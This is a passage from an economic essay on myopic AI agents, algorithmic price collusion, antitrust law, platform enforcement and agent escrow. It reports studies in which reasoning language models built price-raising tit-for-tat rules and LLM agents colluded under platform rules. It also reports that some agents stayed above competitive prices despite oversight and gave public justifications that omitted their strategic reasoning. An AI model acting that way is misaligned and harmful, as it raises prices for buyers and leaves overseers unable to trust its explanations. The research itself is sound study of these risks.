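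A rival that charged 2, for instance, would immediately face a price of 1.33 and earn 0.33. Its best alternative to charging 2.15 is to charge about 1.14, which earns it the same 0.76, so it loses nothing by complying. The fast seller earns 1.21, compared with 0.75 under competition and 1 under ordinary collusion. Buyers can therefore end up worse off than if the two sellers had formed a cartel, even though one seller is completely myopic.

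These figures are for the extreme case, in which the software reacts instantly, its owner never rewrites it, and the owner gives almost full weight to future profits. If the owner cared only about the current period, the prices would be 1.05 and 1.14. So this mechanism still depends on patience, but only that of whoever commits to the software. The rival doesn't have to understand what is happening. Brown and MacKay show that a seller that only adjusts its price in whatever direction raises its profit can also be led to a high price.

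### When people and language models write the rules

A fixed rule can also let myopic agents collude. Suppose each seller in the 60-buyer market chooses a rule that will set its prices for the next 50 rounds, and both choose "start at 4, then copy the rival's last price". Each earns 50 × 120 = 6,000. A seller that charged 3 throughout would earn 180 in the first round and 90 in each of the other 49, totaling 4,590.

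The sellers make only one decision, so they have no later decision to discount. If an agent's reward for choosing a rule is the profit from all 50 rounds, even a step-myopic agent will prefer the rule that keeps prices high. Myopia protects buyers only if the agent chooses each price separately, or if its reward for a rule covers only the first round.

The rule also must not depend on the round number. Otherwise, a seller could cut its price only in the last round and earn 49 × 120 + 180 = 6,060.

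*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this kind of game with 966 people. Working in fixed pairs, they built pricing rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial software. The rules then competed for 50 periods, with the sellers taking turns to change their prices. Prices could range from 2 to 10, and the seller with the lower price made the sale. The rules couldn't depend on the period, and every price in that range could be an equilibrium. Each pair played five games and could revise their rules between games.

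The dashboards offered different kinds of help:

| Help on the dashboard | Average market price |
|---|---|
| None | 3.43 |
| Chatbot with neutral advice | 3.52 |
| Warning about price wars | 4.13 |
| Warning, plus a chatbot that encouraged cooperation | 4.15 |
| Warning, plus a menu of three ready-made rules | 4.26 |
| Warning, plus one button for a recommended rule | 5.28 |

The button in the last row filled in a tit-for-tat rule, which copies the rival's price, and the accompanying text explained that both sellers would earn more if both used it with a starting price of 10. Tit-for-tat made up 40 per cent of the rules in this group, against 8 per cent among people without help. The software supplier only had to show both sellers the same button, without sharing any data between them or making them agree to anything.

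Part of the effect remained when the other seller had never seen the button. Hillenbrand and colleagues took the rules from the first game and matched them by computer with rules that people had written without help. The average price was 0.63 higher than when both sellers' rules were written without help, much less than the increase of 1.85 in the main experiment. It therefore matters a good deal whether both sellers use the same supplier.

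Hillenbrand and colleagues also had language models write the rules and told them to maximise their own average profit. Llama 3.3, an older model, produced lower prices than people without help. More advanced models produced higher prices, especially when they could reason at length before answering, and GLM-5 with reasoning produced the highest prices of any model or group of people. When different reasoning models played each other, the average price was 5.20, about the same as for people who had the button, though the sample was only 15 pairs. Most of these models arrived at tit-for-tat without anyone suggesting it to them.

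### Would firms choose software that colludes?

Firms also have to want such software and keep using it, and the experiment by Normann and colleagues suggests that they may not. Its 300 participants played five repeated games in the 60-buyer market, with a 95 per cent chance of another round after each one. Some could use a pricing algorithm that had learned to collude by playing against other algorithms. It charged 4 as long as both sellers did. If the rival cut its price, the algorithm charged 1, and it returned to 4 once both sellers had charged 1 in the same round.

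One group could hand all pricing decisions to the algorithm for a whole game, and another could override its recommendations at any time. Depending on the group and the game, between 45 and 86 per cent of participants used the algorithm, but fewer did so as they gained experience. By the last game, prices in both groups were lower than among people who had no algorithm. Participants had learned to override it, or to set their own prices and undercut someone using it.

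The punishment was also mild. It could last only one round, so it deters a rival only if 120 + 120δ is at least 180 + 30δ, which requires a δ of at least 2/3. A fully myopic rival would undercut this algorithm every time, whereas the rules on Hillenbrand and colleagues' dashboard threatened even a seller who cared only about the current round. Participants were also free not to use the algorithm.

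Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, studied which pricing programs fully rational firms would choose. They trained a range of programs, sorted them by how well they cooperated and how easily others could exploit them, and simulated firms that chose a program and how quickly it should adapt to its opponent. They did this for two kinds of trial-and-error learner and for language models. When the firms had equal costs, each of the three types had at least one equilibrium in which the firms chose programs that colluded.

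Collusion among Q-learning programs was much weaker when the firms had unequal costs. It also weakened when the programs had fewer rounds together or started out expecting less cooperation. An earlier study by Calvano and colleagues found that collusion survived unequal costs, but in that study the experimenters gave both firms the same learning settings. When firms could choose their own, the one with a cost advantage had less reason to accept a shared high price. Real competitors rarely have identical costs, so they may find it harder to settle on collusive software than the two identical sellers in the 60-buyer market would.

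## Can courts and platforms enforce good agreements and refuse bad ones?

A smart contract carries out its code as written, but a court or platform can first consider what an agreement is for and refuse to enforce it. If courts and platforms could reliably tell honest trade from price-fixing, they would give myopic agents the enforcement they need without also giving it to cartels.

### What courts enforce, refuse and leave alone

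Courts routinely enforce ordinary commercial promises but not cartel agreements. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its second paragraph makes them void, so EU courts won't enforce them. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act makes such agreements illegal, and courts refuse to enforce them too.

Judges can refuse to enforce a cartel agreement without cancelling every deal the cartel touches. In *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959), a buyer refused to pay for onions because the sale was part of a scheme to keep onions off the market. The US Supreme Court made the buyer pay because the sale itself was an ordinary one for a fair price. An order to withhold onions would have made the court part of the scheme.

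The law also punishes cartels. In US private lawsuits, overcharged customers can recover three times their loss. Raising the price from 2 to 4 in the 60-buyer market costs the buyers 120 a round, all of which the sellers gain. Damages of 360 therefore cancel the sellers' expected gain if the buyers win at least a third of the time.

None of this applies without an agreement. SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market* explains that US courts can infer one from circumstantial evidence, such as an exchange of confidential data, but that it is generally legal for firms to knowingly follow each other's prices without agreeing to. One reason is that it is hard to say what else they should do, since a judge who banned the practice would have to tell each seller to set its price as if it didn't know how its rivals would react.

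EU law goes slightly further by prohibiting "concerted practices", in which firms coordinate through some contact short of an agreement. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice considered Eturas, a Lithuanian travel-booking system whose administrator had messaged travel agencies about a cap on online discounts and then built the cap into the software. The court held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless it distanced itself, for example by objecting publicly. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors warn that firms that feed confidential data into a shared pricing tool may be exchanging information illegally. But a firm may still watch its rivals' public prices and adapt to them.

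### Why a short horizon and cartel law fit together

SCOCAblog describes collusion as requiring firms to "make short-run sacrifices for long-run gains". A patient seller may make that sacrifice because it fears retaliation. A fully myopic seller ignores future retaliation, so it has to be compensated at once. The obvious way to arrange that is a contract, but courts won't enforce a contract to collude.

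The table shows the best that the agents can sustain, using the two honest traders of the prisoner's dilemma and the two sellers of the 60-buyer market:

| | Patient (δ = 0.9) | Fully myopic (δ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Traders, if a court enforces their contract | 2 each | 2 each |
| Traders, if it doesn't | 2 each | 1 each |
| Sellers, if a court enforces their price-fixing contract | Price of 4 | Price of 4 |
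| Sellers, if it doesn't | Price of 4 | Price of 2 |

The court's decision determines both pairs' outcomes when the agents are myopic and makes no difference when they are patient. With myopic agents, a court can therefore achieve everything people want from the design by enforcing the first contract and refusing the second. This assumes that sellers can't use smart contracts or price-matching promises instead, and that poor learning doesn't leave them stuck at a high price.

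### California's law on shared pricing software

California has tried to make cartel law fit pricing software. AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, adds two prohibitions concerning a "common pricing algorithm" to the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 325* (2025) defines this as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price or another commercial term. Nobody may use or distribute such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coerce someone else into adopting a price that it recommends.

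The act prohibits only some of the conduct that its broad definition covers. The dashboard button that filled in a tit-for-tat rule for both sellers would probably meet the definition, since both used it and the rule copied the rival's price. But the sellers would probably be within the law, even though prices rose sharply, because they hadn't agreed to anything and nobody had coerced them. The act also seems not to cover the fast seller that leads a slow rival to a high price, because only one firm uses the software, although Brown and MacKay call this coercion.

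The act doesn't define coercion, so courts will have to, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb notes in *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026). The firm adds that a state Senate committee described coercion as imposing negative consequences on someone who doesn't accept the desired price. A software supplier that charged landlords extra for rejecting its recommendations would fit that description. A court could conceivably also apply the rule to a seller that threatened a price war to make a rival follow their shared software, since a price war is a negative consequence, but that would be a bold reading.

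Readers disagree about whether the act covers public data. The California Assembly's legislative analysis, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), says it covers both public and private data. SCOCAblog argues that the act wouldn't reach cases like the one against Yardi, in which a California court found no evidence that the company's rent-setting software passed landlords' confidential data to their competitors. The act's definition uses the words "competitor data", which would normally include a rival's public prices, so the Assembly's reading seems better. But plaintiffs against Yardi would still need to show agreement or coercion, and SCOCAblog is probably right on that point.

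The act may matter more for how cases begin. In US federal courts, a complaint that describes only parallel prices fails, because independent firms might have chosen the same prices. A California complaint now only has to make an agreement plausible, without alleging facts that tend to rule out independent action. The Assembly expected more cases to reach the stage where plaintiffs can demand evidence, which for a pricing agent might include its prompt or its reward. Cleary Gottlieb doubts that the change is large. Plaintiffs still have to prove the agreement to win.

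A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million, or twice the gain or loss if that is higher. Under the usual formula, a fine of twice the gain deters only if the chance of paying it is at least 50%.

California passed another antitrust law in September 2026. CalMatters' *Newsom signs anti-monopoly bill after bruising legislative battle* (2026) reports that it lets the attorney general and district attorneys sue individual businesses for anticompetitive conduct, but that some of its main supporters consider it a hollow victory. Laws on single-firm conduct usually concern powerful firms that shut out rivals, so this one may not help against two ordinary sellers whose agents have learned not to undercut each other.

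### What happened to RealPage

The best-known case about shared pricing software concerns RealPage, the largest US supplier of rent-setting software for apartment buildings, which the federal government sued in August 2024. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the complaint alleged that competing landlords gave the software confidential data about applications, leases, renewals and vacancies, and that the software used the pooled data to recommend rents to all of them. The complaint also alleged that built-in "guardrails" overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up.

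The government argued that landlords had agreed to share data and to use RealPage software they knew would align their prices, so it didn't have to show that they feared retaliation. That makes it a case of explicit collusion, which the law already covers, although the "agreement" consisted of separate contracts between each landlord and RealPage.

RealPage settled in November 2025, and a judge approved the deal the following May (Law360, *United States of America et al v. RealPage, Inc*, 2024). Newsday reported that the company didn't have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing. The settlement bars its software, with narrow exceptions, from using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from an active lease. It must also let landlords reject recommendations, and a monitor will check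 its compliance for three years.

Some of these terms would also hinder tacit collusion. Sellers can punish a secret discount only if they detect it, and year-old leases do little to help them detect it. Another term requires any limit on price changes to be the same for increases and decreases. If software could raise a rent by 5 per cent a week but cut it by only 1 per cent, it would need five weeks to reverse a one-week rise from $2,000 to $2,100, even if every landlord wanted to compete.

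Critics object that the settlement doesn't restrict the use of public data. One told Common Dreams that fixing prices using public data is still price-fixing. The simulations support part of this objection, since pricing programs can learn to collude from each other's posted prices alone. But existing law generally allows such collusion if the landlords haven't agreed to anything, so a settlement under that law could hardly be expected to forbid it.

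Renters brought their own lawsuit against RealPage and many landlords. The settlement fund is $359,925,000, and the settling defendants deny wrongdoing, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. A court had approved the settlements by mid-October 2026, according to Strupp's (2026) *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

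Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states is still pursuing RealPage. The District of Columbia's case also continues, but a judge has cancelled its March 2027 jury trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. The settlements changed the software and compensated renters, but they did not resolve whether competitors make an agreement by knowingly using the same pricing software.

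### A platform that fines its sellers

A platform can penalise whatever its terms forbid, so it doesn't have to prove that an agreement exists. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated market where two language-model agents each chose how much of two goods to produce. The more they produced, the lower the price. Each agent could make one of the goods more cheaply than its rival, so they could collude by taking one good each. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in all six possible pairings.

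The agents played under three regimes. In the first, they had no rules about collusion. In the second, the prompt prohibited collusion, but nobody enforced the ban. In the third, a program looked for signs of collusion, such as a firm specialising in one good or both firms changing their output in step. It followed a published "governance graph", which set out each penalty, what triggered it and how a firm could return to good standing. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35, 75 and 100 per cent of its profit for the round (with a minimum of $200), and finally a temporary suspension.

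Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), with 90 runs per regime:

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scored 3 or 4 | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs scored 4 | 50% | 44% | 6% |

Enforcement lowered the average score in all six pairings. The written prohibition alone had little effect overall, and with two GPT-5 Mini agents the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. This is good evidence that penalties change what these models do when an instruction alone doesn't. The agents still didn't fully comply under enforcement. The program issued 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it took some action in 81 of the 90 runs.

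The experiment didn't use myopic agents, and these fines might not work on them. The program based each round's fines on what the firms had done in earlier rounds, and a fully myopic agent would ignore how its actions affect later fines.

A bigger problem is that the score measures how firms divide the market, which may not be what hurts buyers. The experiment replicates a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which the price of a good is 100 minus half its total output, and making a unit costs one firm 40 and the other 50. In that study, the agents often settled at about 80 units from the cheaper producer and 5 from the other. We can compare this with the one-shot equilibrium and with a division of the market that maximises the firms' joint profit:

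| | Output (cheaper firm, other firm) | Price | Buyers' gain per good | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot equilibrium | 47, 27 | 63.3 | 1,344 | 0 |
| Most profitable division | 60, 0 | 70 | 900 | 4 |
| Division in the earlier study | 80, 5 | 57.5 | 1,806 | 4 |

Both divisions count as severe collusion, but buyers are a third better off under the last one than in the equilibrium. The firms produce more, and whichever firm has lower costs makes nearly all the output. A platform that fined the firms for this would be penalizing conduct that benefits buyers.

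The profits reported by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest this is a real concern. Without rules, the two firms together earned an average of 79,829 per run, which is what they would earn in about 28 rounds of the one-shot equilibrium. The earlier study ran for 50 rounds. If these runs were nearly as long, the supposedly colluding firms earned less than they would have by competing. The experiment therefore shows that a platform can break up a pattern of behaviour, but not that buyers gained.

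### The same rule, different models

A platform open to everyone also has to deal with models that respond differently to its rules. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, presented at ICML 2026, Anto and Vazquez had pairs of language-model agents set prices repeatedly under three kinds of oversight. The overseer either only recorded what the agents did, asked them to revise a price once, or vetoed the price.

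Claude Sonnet 4 moved to the competitive price under the veto. DeepSeek-Chat V3 responded best to requests for revision, which lowered its price past the competitive level. GPT-5.4 mini kept its price too high under all three. In its notes, it treated the overseer's cap as an upper limit, and it set its price just below that, while DeepSeek treated the cap as a target to overshoot. A platform that tested its rule on only one of these models could badly misjudge how the others would respond.

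Reading an agent's explanations isn't a reliable alternative. Anto and Vazquez compared agents' private notes, their public justifications and a structured form for disclosing their strategy. The form was the clearest of the three, but none reliably revealed how an agent understood the rule. The public justifications sometimes left out strategic reasoning that appeared in the notes, and the notes didn't always include an agent's strategic reasoning either.

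### Rewarding price cuts

A platform can make collusion less stable, without looking for it, by deciding which sellers customers see. Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest studied this in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), using theory and simulations with Q-learning sellers. Under their rules, a seller that cuts its price gets more exposure. They found that these rules can greatly benefit buyers, even when the sellers are extremely patient and want to collude. In the simulations, however, the platform might have to take past behaviour into account and treat sellers unequally to achieve this.

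The 60-buyer market shows why it helps to take past behaviour into account. Suppose both sellers charge 4, δ is 0.9, and each threatens to charge 0 for ever after a price cut. Complying is worth 120/(1 − 0.9) = 1,200, while a seller that cuts its price to 3 earns 180 once and then nothing. Now suppose the platform promises to show customers only the price-cutter for the next ten rounds, as long as it keeps its price at 3. The cut is then worth about 1,235, which is more than complying, so the threat no longer deters it. If the rival did retaliate, however, the platform would be hiding from its customers a seller that charges 0.

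This promise of future exposure works only on patient sellers. A fully myopic seller would ignore it but wouldn't need it, because cutting its price is already profitable in the current round. The promise also wouldn't help with a crude learner that never tries a lower price.

Gianluca Brero and colleagues, in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022), trained the platform's display rule by reinforcement learning instead of designing it by hand. The learned rules prevented collusion among reinforcement-learning sellers and still protected buyers when the sellers had unfamiliar costs or behaved differently. Both studies predate language-model sellers, and the varied reactions Anto and Vazquez found are a reason to test such rules again.

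### What should an enforcer look for?

Courts look for an agreement, so they miss tacit collusion. The platform in *Institutional AI* looked for a pattern of output, which can give wrong results. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) defines collusion by how agents would react to a price cut, much as Calvano and colleagues do, which suggests another possible test.

An investigator with access to a seller's software could run it in a copy of the market to see how it reacts to a rival's prices. In the 60-buyer market, suppose the rival cuts its price from 4 to 3. If the software responds with a price of 2, the seller earns 120, the most it can earn in that round, so it is simply competing. If the software responds with a price of 0, the seller earns nothing, and the only plausible purpose is punishment. A tit-for-tat rule would match the price of 3 and earn the seller 90, which is harder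 to classify. As Keppo and colleagues point out, enforcers can't verify how human executives reason either, and have to judge them by their conduct.

This test detects retaliation, so it would rarely catch fully myopic agents. It would also clear sellers that charge too much because they have learned badly. For agents built with short horizons, a more useful test is whether an agreement harms people who haven't signed it.

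The contract between two honest traders passes because nobody outside it loses anything. The contract to charge 4 in the 60-buyer market fails because the buyers lose 120 a round. The enforcer has to ignore some kinds of harm, or it would also refuse a supply contract that lets a new shop take customers from an old one. Antitrust law does this by protecting competition for customers without shielding individual competitors from losing.

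EU law already contains a version of this test. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that improves production or distribution if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable, and the parties don't eliminate competition.

Even so, the test can be hard to apply. Suppose each seller in the 60-buyer market pays 1 to deliver each unit. The highest one-shot equilibrium price is then 3, at which each seller earns 30 × (3 − 1) = 60. Sharing vans could cut their delivery costs to zero, but competition would then lower the price to 2 or less, and each would earn at most 30 × 2 = 60. The buyers would get the whole saving, so the sellers have no reason to share the vans.

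If the sellers could also agree to keep the price at 3, each would earn 90. The buyers would be no worse off than before, so the agreement passes if the enforcer asks only whether outsiders lose. It seems to fail the EU test, because consumers get no share of the benefit. But if the enforcer strikes out the price clause, the sellers might not share their vans, and the saving of 60 would be lost. The sellers could also exaggerate how much they need the clause. The enforcer can't observe what they would do without it, so it has to estimate.

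A platform that handles thousands of contracts an hour would need a simpler rule. It could enforce contracts between buyers and sellers automatically and review only those between sellers that compete for the same customers. That would allow most trade and catch crude cartels. But it would miss price-matching promises, which sellers make to customers, and contracts with a firm's own agent that commit the firm to high prices.

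### Errors in both directions

Some of the debate over AB 325 was about whether to risk banning too much or too little. According to SCOCAblog, an early draft would have restricted any pricing algorithm that several firms in a market used to set prices, even if they hadn't agreed to anything or shared data. That would have covered much tacit collusion, but legislators dropped it because it might also have deterred useful software. Business groups argued that retailers use pricing algorithms to offer the most competitive prices. They also complained about the meaning of "nonpublic competitor data", a phrase that isn't in the final act.

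The RealPage settlement handles the problem with exceptions. A landlord without enough rental history of its own may borrow data from another owner's building if that building is in a different metropolitan area and no competitor there uses the same data. This lets small or new landlords use the software without helping them coordinate with local competitors. The Justice Department notes that choosing such terms requires analysing the particular industry and its facts, which is expensive to repeat for every market.

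To see how the errors trade off, suppose competitors propose 100 agreements. Eighty would each benefit people by 10, and the other 20 are cartels that would each cost buyers 30.

| Enforcer's policy | Lost useful cooperation | Harm from cartels | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce everything | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Refuse everything | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Refuse 90% of cartels and 10% of useful agreements | 80 | 60 | 140 |
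| Refuse 95% of cartels and 20% of useful agreements | 160 | 30 | 190 |

The strictest filter catches one more cartel but also blocks another eight useful agreements, so it isn't the best one here. It would be the better choice if each cartel cost buyers 100.

These figures assume that an agreement collapses when the enforcer refuses it, which is true of fully myopic agents. If a cautious platform refused a contract between patient competitors to share safety data, for example, they could often share it informally, because each would expect to need the other again. Myopic agents couldn't, so a wrongful refusal would end their cooperation. A developer who gives agents short horizons therefore needs a more accurate enforcer, and probably one that lets competitors appeal quickly or ask for approval in advance.

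## Who enforces, and whose patience does that rest on?

An accurate enforcer is of little use unless it also has a reason to enforce. Catching defectors costs money, and an enforcer that holds other people's deposits could keep them. The prospect of losing future business usually stops it. Contracts and fines for myopic agents may therefore work only because someone else in the arrangement is patient.

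### One patient player can be enough

*Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) studies games in which some players play every round and others play only once. Someone who plays once has no later rounds to care about, so they behave like a fully myopic agent. The long-run player could be a platform, and the short-run players the agents that use it.

Suppose each agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with the platform, which sees the agent's move before responding. The platform cooperates with agents that cooperate and defects against the rest. With the standard payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an agent gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates even at δ = 0. The platform could get 3 by defecting against a cooperator, but later agents would then expect the same treatment and defect, leaving it with 1 a round. By the grim-trigger formula,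 the platform keeps cooperating with cooperators if its δ is at least 1/2, which is the same threshold as before, except that now only the platform has to meet it.

If a platform and a myopic agent move at the same time, or if the agent moves second, the agent defects whatever the platform does, so the platform defects too. A platform should therefore have myopic agents deliver their work or hand over their money before it responds, and it should respond within the step they care about.

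A platform that promises to check one job in ten at random can save money by checking one in twenty, and agents see only the checks that happen. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a long-lived player can end up worse off when the others can't see how it randomises. A platform could avoid this problem by choosing jobs by a lottery that everyone can inspect afterwards.

A platform that holds customers' money until each job is finished has less reason to steal it the more it values its future fees. Suppose it charges 1 per cent, the rate given in MARC's *ERC-8183 Agentic Commerce*, the documentation of one payment system for agents. If theft would end its business, and we ignore running costs and legal penalties, its future fees are worth about 75 days of trade at an interest rate of 5 per cent a year. It gains by stealing only if it holds more than that, which few platforms would. But if its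 owners expect to close in 60 days, the remaining fees are worth only about 0.6 of a day's trade, and they gain by stealing if the platform holds more than that.

### What keeps a private judge honest?

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled a judge who can't seize anything. They based the model on the law merchant, a body of commercial rules that medieval traders developed for themselves, and on the fairs of Champagne, where a trader could cheat and leave before anyone noticed. In the model, no two traders meet twice and nobody can see how others have behaved, so without a judge everyone cheats.

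Before each deal, a trader pays a fee to ask the judge whether the other trader has an unpaid judgment. A cheated trader can then complain, and the judge awards damages. Nobody can force the cheat to pay, but a trader with an unpaid judgment finds no honest partners from then on. In one of the paper's examples, honest trade earns each side 1 before the fee of 0.5, and cheating an honest partner earns 2. Complaining costs 0.5, and half the value of any damages is lost in the transfer. Traders then stay honest if their δ is at least 2/3.

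This judge can therefore substitute for information the traders lack, but not for patience. A trader pays damages only to protect later deals, so a fully myopic one would never pay, and an enforcer would have to be able to seize the money.

The judge might also threaten to report a false judgment unless an honest trader pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues find an equilibrium in which traders refuse and don't use the judge in that round, so he loses his fee and gains nothing. They refuse because a trader who pays once can expect the same demand in every later round. Refusing means giving up a round's trade, which is worthwhile only if traders value later rounds enough. In the example, this raises the required δ from 2/3 to 3/4.

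The judge doesn't need to be patient, since he loses the fee at once, but his customers do. A fully myopic trader in the example would pay a bribe of up to 1.5 and cheat its next partner. If all its users were myopic, a platform could easily extort them unless the people behind the agents stepped in. Milgrom and colleagues leave open the case where a cheat bribes the judge to hide a real judgment, which seems harder to them.

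The fairs themselves may have worked quite differently. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, find that the judges were public officials. The counts of Champagne ran courts and appointed wardens who, by the 1260s, could confiscate goods and imprison people. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that the counts protected merchants of every origin because the fairs brought the counts a large and lasting income.

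The French crown took over Champagne in 1285 and needed money more urgently than the previous rulers had. In January 1297 its officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the fair in Lagny and sold their goods. Tax revenue from the other five fairs had risen from 5,800 livres in about 1275 to 8,383 in 1296, but it fell to 3,320 in 1298–9 and 1,760 by about 1310. France was in conflict with Flanders at the time, which would have hurt trade anyway, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from the seizures. But the fall is what we would expect when an enforcer that needs money now replaces one that wants the income to last.

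### Specialised enforcers and communities

A community can also do without an enforcer if its members stop cooperating when someone cheats. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020) compare the two arrangements in *Sustaining Cooperation*. Suppose a group has three members, and an effort of x by one member lowers that member's payoff by x and raises each of the others' payoffs by 100√x, as in one of the paper's examples. If all three work and the only punishment is that cooperation ends, the most effort each can sustain satisfies x = δ × 200√x, which gives x = 400 at δ = 0.1.

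Now suppose one member stops working and punishes shirkers instead, at a cost to itself equal to the harm it does them. At the same δ, the other two can sustain an effort of about 494. They work as long as the effort costs no more than the punishment, which comes in the same round, so their own δ drops out. The enforcer is willing to punish because it benefits from their work, and they would stop working if it let anyone off. The largest punishment it will carry out is

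δ/(1 − δ) × 200√x.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky give everyone the same δ, but only the enforcer's δ appears in this condition. If the two workers were fully myopic, an enforcer with a δ of 1/3 could get each to make an effort of 10,000, the level that maximises the group's total payoff. Without an enforcer, they would make no effort.

Adding a boycott to the punishment makes the enforcer punish less, because it punishes only to preserve future cooperation and a boycott leaves less of that to protect. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that if the enforcer loses no more by punishing than the offender loses by being punished, the group should punish once and then carry on as normal. Where punishment is less effective, the group should add some pressure from the community, such as excluding the offender for a time. Masten (2012), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, similarly concludes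 that courts and communities suit different kinds of transaction, but that courts weaken communities' power to enforce.

Enforcers can also answer to other enforcers, as police officers answer to their superiors. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the top enforcers still behave only because ordinary members would otherwise stop cooperating. Myopic agents can make that threat, since they stop working once they no longer expect punishment. But these agents have to know that the enforcer has failed, and they have no reason of their own to investigate or warn others.

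### From the court to the agent

Courts work slowly and act against people and firms. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that AI agents are not legal entities. A customer cheated by an agent must therefore pursue a person or firm behind it.

The law often treats what software does as the act of whoever uses it. Under the US E-Sign Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid merely because software made it, so long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person bound. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Neither the statute nor that small-claims ruling settles what happens when an agent ignores its instructions. Chan and colleagues suggest that responsibility might extend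 beyond the employee who uses an agent to the managers who review its actions and the company that employs them.

Suppose a firm gains 1 if its trading agent cheats a customer. The customer sues and has a 50 per cent chance of winning 3 from the firm, paid two years later. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the firm's expected loss is worth about 1.36 today, so the firm doesn't want its agent to cheat. Since a myopic agent won't count a lawsuit two years away, the firm has to put a penalty of more than 1 in the agent's reward or block the action.

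This works only if the firm is patient enough. If its annual discount factor is below about 0.82, it would rather let the agent cheat. A firm that expects to close soon might discount the future this heavily, and so might a manager who plans to leave. Firms can also use their agents to collude, and then the firms' patience makes matters worse.

One way to block bad actions is what Chan and colleagues call an "oversight layer". A monitor flags risky actions, and a person or trusted program can reject them before they take effect. The layer can also record who approved what, which helps a court decide who is responsible.

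The customer also has to find out whose agent it was. Otherwise a principal could run hundreds of throwaway agents and abandon each one after it cheated. Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding", which verifies who a person or firm is and links that identity to an agent or its actions. An intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it only when someone had a legal claim. The link could also be evidence of whether an agent made a contract for a particular principal, which the E-Sign Act leaves to be decided case by case.

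Chan and colleagues would also give each running copy of an agent its own ID, which could link it to its records and to any sub-agents it created. A fully myopic agent wouldn't care about its record, but its principal would, because a bad record drives away customers. People lose some anonymity under these systems, and leaked records could help attackers choose their targets.

### Holding the money until the work is done

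Escrow can reduce the need to sue, because a third party holds the client's payment and releases it once the work is done. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for agents to do this on the Ethereum blockchain. The client locks its money in a smart contract, the provider submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether the job is complete. If the evaluator rejects the work or the job expires, the client gets its money back.

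Noda (2026) reported in *ERC-8183 Explained* that there were live deployments on three blockchain networks within six weeks of the proposal. But early use may have been very small. In the *ERC-8183* discussion thread, developers described a live job with a budget of 1 USDC, a digital token worth about a dollar.

Escrow could restore some of the cooperation that fully myopic agents lose because nobody can believe their promises. A client can't refuse to pay a coding agent if the money is already in escrow. The evaluator must be able to judge the work, but doesn't need evidence that would convince a court. The payment must still arrive within the step or episode the coding agent cares about.

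Enforcement now depends on the evaluator. The software company Ethernal quotes a warning in the standard that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily, and adds that the standard provides no arbitration. For valuable jobs, the standard recommends relying on the evaluator's reputation or having it put up a stake.

Suppose careful work costs the coding agent 4. If it works carelessly, it could offer nearly all of that to the evaluator as a bribe for approving the result. An evaluator that earns 0.1 per job, and would lose all later jobs if it took the bribe, refuses only if 0.1 × δ/(1 − δ) is at least about 4, which requires a δ of at least about 0.976. A myopic evaluator would take the bribe however good its reputation was, so an AI evaluator needs either a patient owner who controls what it does or a stake it can lose immediately.

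Ethereum has had shared registries of agents' identities and reputations since January 2026, according to RNWY, a company that publishes trust scores for agents. These may help clients choose an evaluator, but someone still has to check the work. CryptoSlate notes that authorising a payment does not verify that the work was done.

### Choosing which agents take part

Principals can undermine cooperation before any agent acts, for example when two firms each choose a selfish agent. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz propose that a mediator should influence this choice by limiting the options, paying principals for their choices or recommending particular agents.

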